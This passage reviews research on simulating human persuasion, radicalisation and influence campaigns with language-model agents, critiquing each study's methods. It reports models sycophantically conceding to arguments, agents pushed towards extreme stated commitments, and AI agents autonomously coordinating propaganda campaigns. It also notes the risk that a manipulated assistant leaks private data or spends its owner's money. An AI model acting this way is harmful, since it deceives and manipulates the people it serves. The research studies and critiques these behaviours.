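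The researchers then asked the models to predict, as outside observers, whether the poster's view had changed, instead of playing the poster. All eight models accepted fewer replies. Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite went from accepting about 80% to about 20% of the same replies to the same posts. Its total error rate hardly changed, from 45.6% to 46.8%, because it now missed successful arguments instead of accepting failed ones.

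People usually show the opposite pattern, believing that others are easier to persuade than they themselves are. Chen and colleagues suggest that sycophancy explains the models' behaviour. A model playing the poster receives the argument as if it came from a user, and tends to concede. Anthis and colleagues had recommended asking models to predict as experts, rather than play a part, to avoid this problem. In this test, the observer's role brought most of the models' responses to features of the text closer to people's, but it produced too little agreement instead of too much.

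The study has limits that matter for simulations of influence. Its models had no personas, so agents built from long interviews might do better. Each judgement concerned one reply, whereas radicalisation usually takes many encounters. People who post on ChangeMyView are also unusual in asking strangers to argue with them. Still, judging a single reply is simpler than predicting how someone's beliefs will develop over months, and a simulation of radicalisation has to do both.

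### Why critics call validation the central problem

Validation means checking that a simulation represents the real world well enough for its purpose. Larooij and Törnberg examined 35 papers in which language-model agents interact to represent human behaviour. In 22 of them, the main checks were all subjective, such as whether the behaviour looked believable, and 15 of those used no other checks at all. Some researchers had a language model judge whether the agents seemed human.

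Numerical comparisons can also measure the wrong thing. Researchers often simulate social media to test a change to the feed, but they tend to check the simulation by whether its posts read like real ones. A feed's effects depend far more on when users react to one another and what they do next. An agent could imitate an angry post perfectly and still differ from real users in what it shares and when.

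Li and Tao (2026), in *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation*, argue that better agents would not solve this, because results also depend on who sees which message, who acts first, and what everyone knows at the start. A simulation that describes a new law in every agent's instructions, for instance, assumes that the whole population has heard of it. Some critics object that specifying such details brings back the rigid rules of older models. Li and Tao answer that leaving out the details only hides the assumptions in the instructions and software, where they are harder to check.

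Realism may even be a drawback. Zeng, Brown and Rounsevell (2025), in *Too Human to Model*, imagine rebuilding the Bass model, a classic account of how new products spread, with language-model agents. In the original, if F is the share of people who already own the product, the share who buy it next is:

(p + qF)(1 − F)

Here p is the influence of advertising and q is the influence of other owners. If a researcher raises q, sales speed up later on, and the formula shows why. With talking agents, the researcher would have to look for the reason in thousands of conversations, many of them irrelevant. The researcher could instead tell agents to buy the product once more than a certain number of their friends own it, but then the conversations would serve no purpose. This thought experiment has no data behind it, but it shows how a simulation can match people closely and still leave researchers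 unsure why anything happened.

Supporters of simulation, such as Anthis and colleagues, reply that exploratory studies can tolerate some false leads. Wu and colleagues take a middle position. They say that if agents have the right average but too little variety, a researcher can report a broad pattern, such as a population splitting into camps, but not the exact size of each camp or how an individual agent came to join one. If the average is also wrong, even the broad pattern may mislead.

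Few researchers gather enough evidence to know which case they are in. Of 21 prominent studies that Wu and colleagues reviewed, 14 compared their results with human data. Nine of those checked for variety, and seven found too little. More of the studies, 20 of the 21, tested whether at least some changes in wording, model or settings altered the results, although nine varied only one thing. Larooij and Törnberg had earlier judged that none of the studies in their sample did this adequately, and that most relied on a single run.

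### What a good test looks like

A researcher might want to know whether hiding the number of shares on a post slows the spread of a false rumour. A good test of the simulation would compare it with a real experiment on the same change. The simulated and real effects of hiding the number should match, since that effect is what the researcher wants to predict. The experiment should be newer than the model's training data, and ideally the researcher would publish the prediction before anyone collects the human results. The comparison should include the range of behaviour as well as the average, because a few people who share constantly can determine how far a rumour travels.

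The researcher should also run the simulation many times, reword the instructions and try models from different companies. An effect that disappears when "post" is changed to "message" in the instructions has little to do with people. Taillandier and colleagues regard these checks as a minimum even for exploratory work, which they say should also end in a prediction that someone can test outside the simulation.

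Another recommended check is whether the agents' conversations affect the result. The researcher replaces each agent with a simple program that shares posts at random without reading them, at the same overall rate as the agents. If a rumour spreads in the same way, the conversations don't explain its spread. People judging whether the agents behaved sensibly should look at the record of what the agents did, not the reasons they gave, because a fluent explanation can make a poor decision look reasonable.

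Research on radicalisation can meet only part of this standard. No ethical experiment can try to turn people into extremists to see whether a simulation was right, so researchers can't rely on the usual defence of exploratory work, that a human study will catch its mistakes. They can test the components separately, for instance by checking whether agents respond to a single argument as people do. All eight models did badly on a test of this kind based on ChangeMyView.

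## Can one agent radicalise another?

In two experiments from 2026, researchers tried to make agents more extreme. In one, an influencer agent talked privately with a simulated person for 30 turns. In the other, researchers put a handful of agents with fixed extreme views into a population of about a hundred. The other agents' answers became more extreme in both experiments. This shift is hard to interpret, because an agent that gives extreme answers may only be going along with the text it was given.

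### A private conversation

In *AI Agents are Vulnerable to Radicalization*, Seckin, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) built 3,309 simulated people from the 2024 General Social Survey, each based on one real respondent's answers on matters such as age, religion, politics and trust in others. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, ran both the simulated person, called the target, and the influencer agent.

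The influencer first chatted with the target to find a belief that mattered to it. Most of the paper's examples are mild, such as the belief that retirement improves the quality of life or that time outdoors is good for health. The target then picked the belief that mattered least to it from a list of ten, which included the beliefs that mountains are more inspiring than beaches and that violets are more appealing than roses. The program left this opening phase out of the conversation that followed.

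In the "resonance" condition, the influencer pushed the target to hold its important belief more extremely. In the "persuasion" condition, the influencer promoted the unimportant belief instead. Each condition had a control, in which the influencer discussed the same belief neutrally. Every five turns, the target answered questions on six measures:

- how important the belief was to it
- how much warmer it felt towards the belief's supporters than towards its opponents
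- how much money it would give each month to support the belief
- how many hours a week it would spend on the belief
- whether it would join a protest for the belief that might turn violent
- whether it would go to war for the belief

The target's answers on all six measures were more extreme when the influencer pushed than when it stayed neutral, even for beliefs the target had ranked last. Willingness to join a violent protest shifted least readily when the influencer pushed. It fell at first in both conditions, and the pushed targets scored slightly higher only after about ten turns. With more than 3,000 personas, even a very small difference can be statistically significant.

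To compare resonance with persuasion, the researchers calculated a difference in differences for each measure:

Δ = (R_U − R_C) − (P_U − P_C)

R and P are the average answers in the resonance and persuasion conditions. The subscript U marks conversations in which the influencer pushed without a set tactic, and C marks the controls. Suppose that targets in the resonance condition would spend 20 hours a week on their belief after talking to the influencer and 8 hours after a neutral talk, and that the figures in the persuasion condition are 9 and 4. Then Δ = (20 − 8) − (9 − 4) = 7 hours. The targets cared more about the important belief to begin with (8 hours against 4), but this difference is part of both R_U and R_C, so it cancels out.

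Δ was positive for all six measures and grew as the conversations went on, so reinforcing an existing belief had more effect than promoting a new one. Δ was above zero from the beginning, which Seckin and colleagues attribute to the target's existing preference for the important belief. But that preference should cancel out, as in the example. A quick reaction to the influencer's first messages would be a better explanation.

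Subject matter may also account for part of the gap. The important beliefs concerned topics such as health, work and money, while the unimportant ones were all trivial preferences. Regardless of one's prior beliefs, it makes more sense to give money to a cause connected with financial hardship than to one promoting the view that violets are superior. A fairer comparison would use the same belief in both conditions and vary only how much the target cared about it.

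Another difficulty is that the researchers told the influencer how committed it should be. When it was pushing the belief, its instructions gave it strong feelings about it and large commitments of money and time, whereas in the controls it had neutral feelings and no commitments. The questionnaire asked the target about the same three things, so a target that copied what its partner had mentioned would look radicalised on half of the measures. Copying is a less likely explanation for the answers about protest and war, which the influencer's instructions didn't mention.

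### Related beliefs and confused agents

The target might just have been agreeing, or giving higher numbers as the conversation went on, so the researchers also asked it about two other beliefs during the resonance conversations. One was the unimportant belief, and the other was a belief that the target had said went naturally with its important one. Answers about the related belief rose along with those about the important belief, while answers about the unimportant one stayed low. Seckin and colleagues take this as evidence that agents have connected systems of belief, as people do.

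The result shows that the target was not raising every number it gave. It is weaker evidence that the target was not just agreeing with the other agent, because the related beliefs were often close to restatements of the important ones. One target's important belief was that time outdoors improves mental and physical well-being, and its related belief was that fresh air and hard work promote physical and mental clarity. An agent humouring an enthusiast about one of these beliefs would probably humour them about the other.

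The team also compared eight versions of the influencer in the resonance condition. One had no set tactic, and the others each used only one, such as flattery, emotional support, unverified claims or criticism of the belief's opponents. All eight produced more extreme answers than the control, and the increase was usually sharp early on, but no tactic was best on every measure.

Criticising opponents produced the strongest commitments of time and the greatest acceptance of violence, yet it widened the gap in warmth between supporters and opponents less than other tactics did. Two of the researchers read 615 of the targets' explanations to find out why. Some agents had mixed up the two sides. One target believed that excessive social media use is stressful and isolating, but gave the belief's supporters 30 out of 100 for warmth and its opponents 80. Its explanation showed that it had taken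 "supporters" to mean people who support excessive social media use. In other conversations, the influencer misunderstood the target's belief and spent its time attacking that belief.

Targets rated opponents above supporters in only about 2.5% of conversations, or 4.3% when the influencer was criticising opponents. The odd result disappeared once the researchers removed these cases. A few misunderstandings had created a false finding about the psychology of influence. The researchers could discover this only because they had asked for explanations as well as ratings.

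Rewording the question about war also changed the results, apparently because the new wording triggered the model's safety training. Some targets answered that they were AI models without feelings, time or money. There were almost no such replies at first, but they made up 6% to 8% of answers by the end of the resonance conversations. Removing them did not change the main results. The paper reports the same pattern in two other open models but gives detailed results for only one, Qwen3-8B. All of the named models are small, so the experiment provides little evidence about the most capable ones.

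### Five extremists among 104 agents

Chen and colleagues used much newer models and studied a crowd. They instructed five agents, the extremists, never to change their minds, and placed them among 99 ordinary agents in a network where each agent had six neighbours on average. The extremists' message spread from neighbour to neighbour. In each round, the ordinary agents answered six questions on a scale from 1 to 7 and wrote a diary entry, which they could read in later rounds. The extremists always answered 1 or 7.

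One scenario was a congressional election, in which agents answered questions such as how willing they were to back an outsider candidate or to share an unverified claim that past elections had been rigged. The table shows how far the average answer moved towards the extremists' position.

| Underlying model | Final shift, all 104 agents | Final shift, 99 ordinary agents | Ordinary agents after round 1 |
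|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2.78 | 2.72 | 2.79 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2.89 | 2.83 | 2.78 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 2.86 | 2.80 | 2.82 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.90 | 0.74 | 2.46 |

A shift of 2.8 is large on a scale whose ends are only six points apart. With DeepSeek's model, average willingness to share the rigging claim rose from 1.8 to 5.6.

The headline figures include the extremists' own answers, which raise the average even if they convince nobody. Five agents answering six points above everyone else would add 5 × 6 ÷ 104, or 0.29 points. The starting averages were less than six points below the extremists' answers, so the extremists actually added 0.20. This makes little difference to the three models with large shifts, but it is more than a fifth of Claude's total.

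After one round, Claude's agents had moved nearly as far as the others, but most of that change disappeared in the second round. An experiment that stopped after the first round would have found hardly any difference between the four models. The study does not establish why Claude's agents moved back.

None of the agents refused to take part, although the extremists had instructions to spread stories of election fraud and, in another scenario, to encourage bank runs. If safety training made Claude's shift smaller, it therefore didn't do so through refusals. Ordinary agents also had little opportunity to object in the survey, because their replies were supposed to contain only six numbers.

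### How much did the extremists cause?

These figures don't separate the effect of the extremists from the effect of interaction itself. Chen and colleagues measured the shift from a survey taken before any interaction, and attribute it to introducing extremists and letting the population interact. To isolate the extremists' effect, the researchers would have had to run the same election with 104 ordinary agents and see how far their answers moved.

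Agents' opinions often shift even when there are no extremists among them. In OASIS, agents who were already cautious about Halen's novel became more cautious as they talked. *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (2026) reports that groups run by some families of models ended up outside the range of opinions they had started with, drawn towards a hidden leaning of the agents' own. The diaries could add to this drift, because an agent that records a slightly stronger view rereads it before answering the next survey.

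Language models do not usually drift towards spreading unverified claims about elections, so the extremists' message probably caused much of the shift in the election scenario. The financial crisis scenario is harder to interpret. With one, five and ten extremists, the ordinary agents moved by 2.79, 2.80 and 2.76 points respectively. One extremist may be enough to reach the whole network, since agents who receive the message pass it on. But the crisis itself, or repeated questions about it, could have frightened the agents and produced the same figures. The run with no extremists again consisted only of the initial survey, so the experiment can't distinguish these explanations.

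The prisoner's dilemma scenario did have a proper baseline. The same agents played five rounds with and without extremists, who betrayed their partners every time. Cooperation fell from 95.4% of choices to 83.0% with GPT-5.5, and from 77.9% to 65.4% with GLM-4.7.

Some of this fall in cooperation is automatic, because the five extremists never cooperate and, with about six neighbours each, make roughly 5% of all the choices. Their neighbours make about another 5% in games against them, and may sensibly stop cooperating with agents that always betray them. For GPT-5.5, these two effects together could account for about 9 of the 12 points. The remaining 3 points, the part most like contagion, would have to come from ordinary agents cooperating less with one another. This estimate is rough because it assumes that the extremists had an average number of neighbours.

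### Echo chambers and relayed opinions

Agents can also become more extreme when nobody is trying to influence them. Ohagi (2024), in *Polarization of Autonomous Generative AI Agents Under Echo Chambers*, asked 100 ChatGPT agents whether AI should have human rights. Twenty agents started at each of five stances, from −2 ("absolutely must give") to 2 ("absolutely must not give"). In each of ten turns, every agent read the opinions of five others and then restated its own.

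A setting called α determined how much of an echo chamber the agents were in. For an agent with a positive stance s_i, the likelihood of hearing from an agent with stance s_j depended on this weight:

1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(s_j − s_i)))

When α is 1, an agent at 1 gives a weight of 0.73 to agents at 2 and 0.05 to agents at −2. When α is 0.5, the weights are 0.62 and 0.18, so the agent hears from opponents more often.

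With GPT-4 and the weaker echo chamber setting, 99 of the 100 agents ended up saying that AI absolutely must not have human rights. With the stronger setting, 55 took that position and 45 took the opposite extreme. The strength of the echo chamber determined whether the agents formed one camp or two, but they became extreme either way. When Ohagi started 60 of the agents mildly in favour of rights, all of them moved to the extreme in favour under the weaker setting.

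Agents whose personas included one line describing them as stubborn held almost exactly the same views after ten turns as at the start. How easily a simulated person radicalises may therefore depend on a sentence the researcher chose, which is a serious problem for anyone using these simulations to learn how easily real people radicalise.

Other experiments found the opposite tendency. In *Simulating Opinion Dynamics with Networks of LLM-based Agents* (Chuang, Goyal and colleagues, 2023), agents tended to agree on whatever was scientifically accurate. They split into camps only after the researchers told them to favour information that confirmed their views. *Redundancy Is Not Independence* (2026) cites work in which discussion strengthened, created or reversed agents' biases, depending on group size. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) reports that participating in Moltbook,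 a real social network for AI agents, hardly changed what individual agents wrote.

*Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026), the largest recent experiment on persuasion among agents, tracked how influence passes from one agent to the next. The researchers ran 4,400 simulations with four GPT and Gemini models, 55 policy statements, and networks of 18 to 42 agents. In each simulation, either one agent argued for the statement or two agents argued opposite sides. After each of ten rounds, the researchers combined the probabilities the model gave to seven possible answers into a score from 0 to 1. An agent evenly split between the fifth and sixth answers would score 0.75.

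With a single persuader, 69% to 83% of agents in the sparser networks moved at least 0.1 towards its position, compared with 22% to 52% in the densest network. With two opposed persuaders, the average position ended much closer to the answer the model gave when asked on its own, but many agents that started neutral swung back and forth between the two sides.

Ordinary agents also passed on the persuaders' views, although nobody had told them to persuade. With two persuaders, seeing an ordinary agent repeat the opposing side's view was associated with a further shift of 0.015 to 0.053 over a whole run. Seeing the opposing persuader's own posts was associated with a shift of 0.22 to 0.32. The researchers did not randomise which agents saw which posts, so these associations may not be causal. The program also rewrote each agent's persona to match its latest score, so an agent that had moved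 a little was then instructed to hold its new view, which could make a temporary shift last.

### Do the agents believe any of it?

The agents in the cascade study announced a reversal of their views in only 0.18% of their messages and a softening in 12.4%, even while their scores were moving. Someone reading only the conversations would have missed most of the change. But the score is based on probabilities and measures only what the model is likely to answer, and the researchers define "belief" as movement on that score.

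People sometimes agree in public and disagree in private. In the psychologist Solomon Asch's experiments, participants gave plainly wrong answers because everyone else in the room did. *Silent Dissent* (Ni and Zou, 2026) tested whether agents do something similar by examining the model's internal activity. The questions had an unstated middle step. For example, naming the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is located requires working out that the country is Spain. Three other agents all gave a wrong answer, such as Rome, and the researchers checked whether the model was still representing "Spain" as it replied.

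Qwen3.5-4B agents gave in on 8% of questions, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct agents on 90%. In three of the four models, agents that had given in still represented their original middle step clearly more often than an unrelated one. In Llama, this difference was faint at first but became much clearer when the researchers hid the agent's own earlier answer. Ni and Zou call such agents silent dissenters, but add that an agent can represent a fact without believing it.

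Seckin's team used the same model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for its targets. This model abandons a correct answer nine times out of ten when three others disagree, so it is a poor choice for showing that agents in general can be radicalised. The comparison is not exact, because the factual questions had right answers and the agents answering them had no personas. Still, the model's tendency to give way makes compliance a more likely explanation for the targets' extreme answers.

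Newer models can be much less likely to change their answers during a discussion. Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, had small groups of models without personas, including several versions of GPT-5.6, discuss 50 political and social questions. In at least 92% of comparisons, a model chose the same answer at the end of the discussion as at the beginning. How much the models said they agreed depended mostly on the tone they had been told to adopt. They reported strong agreement in 71% to 96% of replies, depending on the group, when told to be friendly, but in only 10% to 19% when told to be hostile.

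Deliberate persuasion has produced larger changes. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) had pairs of models debate moral dilemmas and questions about safety, again without personas. They then tested the models' stated positions, and also their behaviour, using tasks in which choosing one tool over another implied a position. After the debates, GPT-5 had changed its stated position in 54.7% of cases and its behaviour in 40.6%. For Claude Sonnet 4, the figures were 24.9% and 40.0%. So either an agent's stated position or its behaviour may change without the other.

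Targets in the radicalisation experiment answered that they would give money, spend time and go to war, but none had to act on those answers. The researchers did not test whether a target would keep its new views when challenged, which they suggest as a next step. The conversation did not retrain the model, so the new views existed only in the text of that conversation. Starting again with the same persona would bring back the original views.

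The difference between belief and compliance may not matter much for the security of AI agents. Seckin and colleagues worry that someone could manipulate a personal assistant into revealing private information or spending its owner's money. The owner would lose the money whether the assistant was convinced or only complied. Many assistants now also keep a memory between conversations, so text that changes their answers can keep affecting them later.

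The difference matters to anyone who wants to learn about human radicalisation, which usually involves convictions that outlast a conversation. Seckin and colleagues rule out using their results this way, stating that "AI agents are not models of humans". They add that, ethics aside, the experiment could not work the same way with people, who would remember being asked every few minutes whether they would go to war, and the question would change the rest of the conversation.

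## What do simulated influence campaigns show?

The extremists in Chen and colleagues' simulated election only had to hold their views and pass them on. An influence operation also needs accounts that work together while appearing unconnected. Real operations are hard to study because outsiders rarely know for certain which accounts are involved, and nobody can rerun an election to see what would have happened without the operation. In a simulation, the researcher knows which accounts belong to the campaign, having created them, and can rerun the same events without them.

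### Ten campaigners among fifty users

In *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, Orlando, Ye and colleagues (2026) simulated the social network X with 50 agents, all run by Meta's open model Llama 3.3 70B. Ten agents campaigned for a political candidate and tried to spread a hashtag that the others didn't know at the start. The other 40 were ordinary users with profiles drawn from real Twitter accounts active around the 2020 US election. Half of these users sympathised with the campaign's message and half opposed it. Over 50 rounds, agents could post, comment, re-share, follow others or stay silent.

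The researchers varied how much the campaign agents knew. In the first condition, the agents knew only the goal, and in the second, they also knew which other accounts were on their side. In the third, they also held a private discussion every five rounds, where they reviewed how their posts had done and each proposed three ideas. A separate agent then counted the proposals and sent the five most popular back to the group as its plan. The published version has ten runs of each condition, up from three in the 2025 preprint by Orlando, Ye and colleagues.

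Orlando's team measured coordination in several ways. An agent creates a link by commenting on or re-sharing someone's post, and density is the share of possible links between campaign agents that formed. Clustering is high when two agents linked to the same third agent are also linked to each other, and reciprocity is high when links run both ways. Message similarity compares the meaning of the agents' posts, with 1 as the maximum. Shared re-sharing compares which posts two agents re-shared. If each re-shared four posts and they had two in common, the simplest version of the score would be 2 ÷ 4, or 0.5. The study's version gives less weight to posts that many agents re-shared.

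| Measure | Knew the goal | Also knew their allies | Also planned together | Ordinary agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Density | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.45–0.47 |
| Clustering | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.65–0.71 |
| Reciprocity | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.39–0.41 |
| Positive tone of comments within the group | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.64–0.65 |
| Message similarity | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.61–0.64 |
| Shared re-sharing | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.11 |

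The main finding is that agents who only knew who their allies were coordinated nearly as well, on the first four measures, as agents who also planned together. Density and reciprocity were slightly higher without planning. Planning made more difference to whether agents said the same things and promoted the same posts. Knowing their allies produced only 0.01 of the total 0.05 gain in message similarity and 0.03 of the 0.08 gain in shared re-sharing.

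The researchers write that they gave the agents no explicit guidelines on coordination, but the instructions in the second condition named each agent's allies, ordered it to coordinate with them, and added that this was "not optional". The experiment therefore can't show that knowing one's allies is enough to make agents coordinate. To test that, the researchers would need another condition in which agents receive the names without the order.

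In the first condition, agents did not know who their allies were, yet 83% of their re-shares were of allies' posts, although allies made up only 9 of the 49 other accounts. This is probably because an agent looking for posts that favour the candidate will mostly find posts by the rest of the campaign. A shared goal may therefore be enough to produce much of what looks like coordination from outside.

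Orlando and colleagues also ran each condition once with 500 agents, 100 of them campaigners. Most of the measures again rose with the amount of information, and planning again added most to shared re-sharing, which rose from 0.28 to 0.32 to 0.40. This is some evidence that the pattern doesn't depend on having 50 agents, but with only one run per condition, we can't tell how much of any difference is due to chance. Group size can matter a great deal. According to *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2026), interaction can amplify a model's biases, create new ones or reverse its preferences, and these effects do not grow in proportion to the number of agents.

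### What the other forty did

Ordinary agents re-shared posts from better-informed campaigns more often, with each post re-shared 0.75 times on average in the first condition, 1.02 times in the second and 1.19 times in the third. The number of comments per post and the variety of ordinary agents who responded hardly changed. Including the campaign post itself and all the re-shares and replies that followed from it, the average total rose from 3.74 posts to 4.22 and then 4.37.

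The hashtag appeared in 42% of original posts in the first condition, 47% in the second and 54% in the third. These percentages include the campaigners' own posts, so they don't measure how widely other agents adopted the hashtag. The percentages, their standard deviations and the re-shares per post are identical to those in the preprint, which had three runs. The published version reports ten runs, so these results probably still come from the original three.

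In the preprint, more than 80% of sympathetic agents had used the hashtag after seeing ten or fewer campaign posts, while opponents needed to see more. Coordination had no measurable effect on how many posts an agent saw before using the hashtag, or on how long the agent took to use it after first encountering the campaign.

These results are not evidence of persuasion, because Orlando and colleagues did not measure what ordinary agents believed about the candidate. They point out in the preprint that using a hashtag does not necessarily mean endorsing the campaign. People often use a campaign's hashtag to argue against it. The simulated platform also had no moderators, and one account in five belonged to the campaign, far more than in real operations. The researchers ask readers to treat the results as comparisons between the three conditions, not estimates of real impact.

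Luca Luceri, one of the researchers, calls automated campaigns of this kind "already technically possible" in *USC Study Finds AI Agents Can Autonomously Coordinate Propaganda Campaigns* (Ballon, 2026), a University of Southern California article. The experiment supports this as far as running a campaign goes. Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model, chose what to post and whom to support in each round without a person approving each step. The ability depends on the model, since smaller ones often struggled to write campaign posts that fitted the context, but Llama 3.3 70B was already old when the study appeared.

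### A campaign among 10,000 civilians

Olejnik, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *IO Factory*, tried to follow a simulated campaign through to a change in belief. Their simulator runs on OASIS, the imitation social network described earlier. Ordinary users, called civilians, each have a score from 0 to 10 for beliefs such as trust in public institutions. The campaign's agents, called operators, post from accounts that look like any others. An AI manager with no public account reads reports on the campaign's progress and sends the operators guidance. People choose which belief to target and whether to raise or lower it.

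For every run with a campaign, the researchers made a matching baseline run with the same civilians and settings but no operators or manager. This comparison is missing from the financial crisis scenario in Chen's study, where fear of the crisis itself could have moved the agents. Olejnik and colleagues call their measure directional lift:

lift = q × [(average at end − average at start, with campaign) − (average at end − average at start, without campaign)]

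The value of q is 1 if the campaign aims to raise the score and −1 if it aims to lower it, so a positive lift means movement in the campaign's direction. Suppose a campaign aims to reduce trust in public institutions, and average trust falls from 6.0 to 5.5 with the campaign and to 5.8 without it. The lift is −1 × (−0.5 − (−0.2)), or 0.3. The other 0.2 points of the fall would have happened anyway.

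The researchers ran two studies, each with 13 matched pairs of runs, 10,000 civilians and 1,000 operators. One campaign tried to raise both support for eating insects and trust in Russia, and the other tried to lower trust in public institutions. In the table, an exposure is a recorded encounter between a civilian and a post, whoever wrote it.

| Target | Directional lift | Exposures that changed a score | Civilians' posts on the topic |
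|---|---|---|---|
| Raise support for eating insects | 0.132 | 29.3% | 1.0% |
| Raise trust in Russia | 0.130 | 33.5% | 2.9% |
| Lower trust in public institutions | 0.336 | 90.4% | 42.6% |

All three lifts were statistically significant. The first two were almost identical, although civilians wrote about Russia nearly three times as often as about eating insects. An analyst who judged the campaign by how much people discussed its subject would have misjudged its effect on the scores.

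The averages also don't show that civilians became more divided. In the public institutions study, the researchers' measure of the spread of civilians' scores was 3.87 at the end of the baseline runs and 4.71 at the end of the campaign runs. A small fall in average trust can therefore mean much larger changes in some civilians and none in others.

Another run simulated 100,000 civilians and 10,000 operators. Olejnik and colleagues present it as showing that the software works at that size, and take their evidence about belief from the smaller matched runs. Olejnik goes further in *How we built and ran the first fully autonomous information operation*, describing the results of the larger runs as consistent with those of the smaller ones.

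### A rule chosen in advance

A lift of 0.336 is about 3% of the length of the scale. The size of the effect is partly the researchers' assumption, because they chose the rule that turns an encounter with a post into a change of belief. The result is therefore not a prediction that such a campaign would lower trust in public institutions by a third of a point out of ten.

The rule works as follows. When a civilian encounters a post, a language model acting as a judge scores the post's relevance to the belief, which way it points, how persuasive it is and how confident the judge is in its reading. If the post qualifies, the program multiplies seven numbers:

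change = persuasiveness × judge's confidence × trust in the source × how readily this civilian changes × weight for repetition × update rate × direction

The repetition weight shrinks each time the civilian sees the same post again, down to a set minimum. In an invented example, a post scores 0.5 for persuasiveness and 0.8 for confidence, and the civilian's trust in the source is 0.6. The civilian's own weight and the repetition weight are both 1, the update rate is 0.1 and the direction is −1. The change is then −0.024. If the researchers had set the update rate at 0.2, the change would have been −0.048 and the campaign's lift would have roughly doubled, but the experiment doesn't show which rate is right for people.

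Even the direction of the result depends heavily on the rule. If civilians see operators' posts that the judge scores as hostile to public institutions, trust has to fall relative to the baseline unless other posts push it back up. The simulation mainly tested whether the operators could write posts that the judge scored as relevant and get them in front of civilians. They did, and about half of the civilians had some recorded interaction with an operator. Statistical significance here means that the simulator produces similar results each time it runs, which it would do even if the rule didn't match how real people respond.

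The judge is another weak point. The main runs used one model, Google's Gemma 4 31B, both to write the posts and to score them, and a model may give higher scores to arguments in its own style. In the test based on ChangeMyView, eight language models did little better than chance at identifying which arguments had changed someone's mind. Olejnik and colleagues say that the judge's scores are not "ground truth" and that their results do not estimate real-world persuasion. They recommend checking the judge against human ratings and repeating the runs with other models.

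The table also doesn't show that trust in public institutions is easier to shift than trust in Russia. One campaign had two targets and the other had one, the subjects differed, and the judge treated far more of the posts in the second study as relevant.

Another limit is that the baseline has no campaign at all, so the lift combines the effects of the 1,000 extra accounts, their coordination and the manager's changes of plan. A thousand simple bots repeating one message might have produced a similar lift. To find out whether coordination or adaptation adds anything, the researchers would have to compare the full campaign with one of the same size that lacks it. Orlando's team made a comparison of this kind but did not measure belief.

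On his blog, Olejnik, the study's lead author, calls the result the first fully autonomous information operation. The AI chose the individual actions and revised the guidance during the campaign, but people set its aims and limits, and ordinary code decided when each stage could begin and checked every action before it took effect. The blog also reports that the system works with several families of models. This shows that the software runs with them, but the paper does not establish whether the campaigns would behave the same way.

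The clearest achievement of *IO Factory* is its record linking every change in a civilian's score to the encounter that caused it, the post, the account that wrote it and the guidance that account had received. Someone who doubts the 0.336 figure can look up which accounts and posts produced it, or change the belief rule and run the campaign again. Real platforms have no such record, because their operators don't know what users believed before and after reading a post. Some questions also depend much less on the belief rule. If a change to the feed halves the number of civilians who see campaign posts, that result is informative even if the update rate is wrong, provided the simulated feed and users behave realistically. Tests of this kind are a large part of the case for building such simulators.

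### Asking the agents what they believe

Researchers can ask the model directly instead of writing a rule. Buitrago López, Montoro Aguilera and colleagues (2026) did this with networks of 1,000 agents in *Execution and assessment of agentic influence operations in simulated social networks*. They varied the share of accounts belonging to the campaign from 0% to 45% and ran each version five times. Before the campaign and at four points during it, they gave a language model an agent's persona and the posts that agent had read, and asked how strongly the agent believed the campaign's claim.

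In these simulations, a campaign could reach most agents without changing their beliefs much. One campaign that supported an already popular view usually reached more than 80% of ordinary agents, even with few accounts, but agreement with the view was rising anyway and the campaign added little. Another campaign introduced a new claim and needed 30% of all accounts to reach the same share of agents. Without a campaign, agreement with that claim fell over time. A small campaign mostly slowed the fall, and only a large one reversed it. A third campaign, which argued against a popular view, had the largest effect on belief.

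The three campaigns concerned immigration, relations between China, Europe and the United States, and the war in Ukraine. Their results may therefore differ more because of their subjects than their methods, as Buitrago López and colleagues acknowledge. The baselines are more informative because they show that agreement drifted up or down even without a campaign. Comparing beliefs only before and after would therefore have overstated the effect of the campaign for the already popular view, since agreement with that view was rising anyway.

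The paper's main score for belief change may be flawed. The program turns each agent's answers to five questions into five numbers, normalises them and measures how much the pattern has changed. Normalising usually means dividing each number by the sum of all five. If it does here, an agent whose five answers all rose from 0.2 to 0.8 would be scored as unchanged, because the pattern would be the same. The findings above come from the paper's graphs of average agreement, which don't have this problem.

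Asking the model also relies on an assumption about how people respond to messages, but that assumption is inside the model, where nobody can read or adjust it. An agent may report a new belief because it is going along with twenty posts it has just read in favour of that belief, as in the radicalisation experiments. The rule in *IO Factory* may be just as wrong about people, but a critic can at least see it.

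### Can anyone spot the campaign?

Orlando's campaign agents were easy to tell apart from ordinary ones. Their messages were more alike, they re-shared more of the same posts, and they were more densely linked to one another. Ballon reports that the team suggested platforms should pay less attention to the content of individual posts and more to how accounts behave together. But the researchers didn't build a detector to test this, and their campaign agents had no purpose other than the campaign.

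Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026), in *TeleTwin*, tested detectors on real data and in a simulation of the same network. They collected 1.07 million messages from 195 public channels on Telegram, a messaging service, covering the conflicts between Israel and Gaza and between Israel and Iran from March to August 2025. They then simulated 100 of the channels using only data from before June, and fed the simulation real messages from official sources and state media as news. When war broke out between Israel and Iran on 13 June, the simulated channels reacted without instructions to do so, but too weakly. Their messages about the conflict rose to 2.2 times the previous week's level, compared with 10.6 times on the real channels.

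The researchers added invented campaigns, about fictional organisations or vague rumours, to their copy of the real data and to the simulation. They posted nothing on Telegram. Because they knew which channels belonged to each campaign, they could score the detectors exactly. The score is the chance that a detector ranks a random campaign channel as more suspicious than a random ordinary one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

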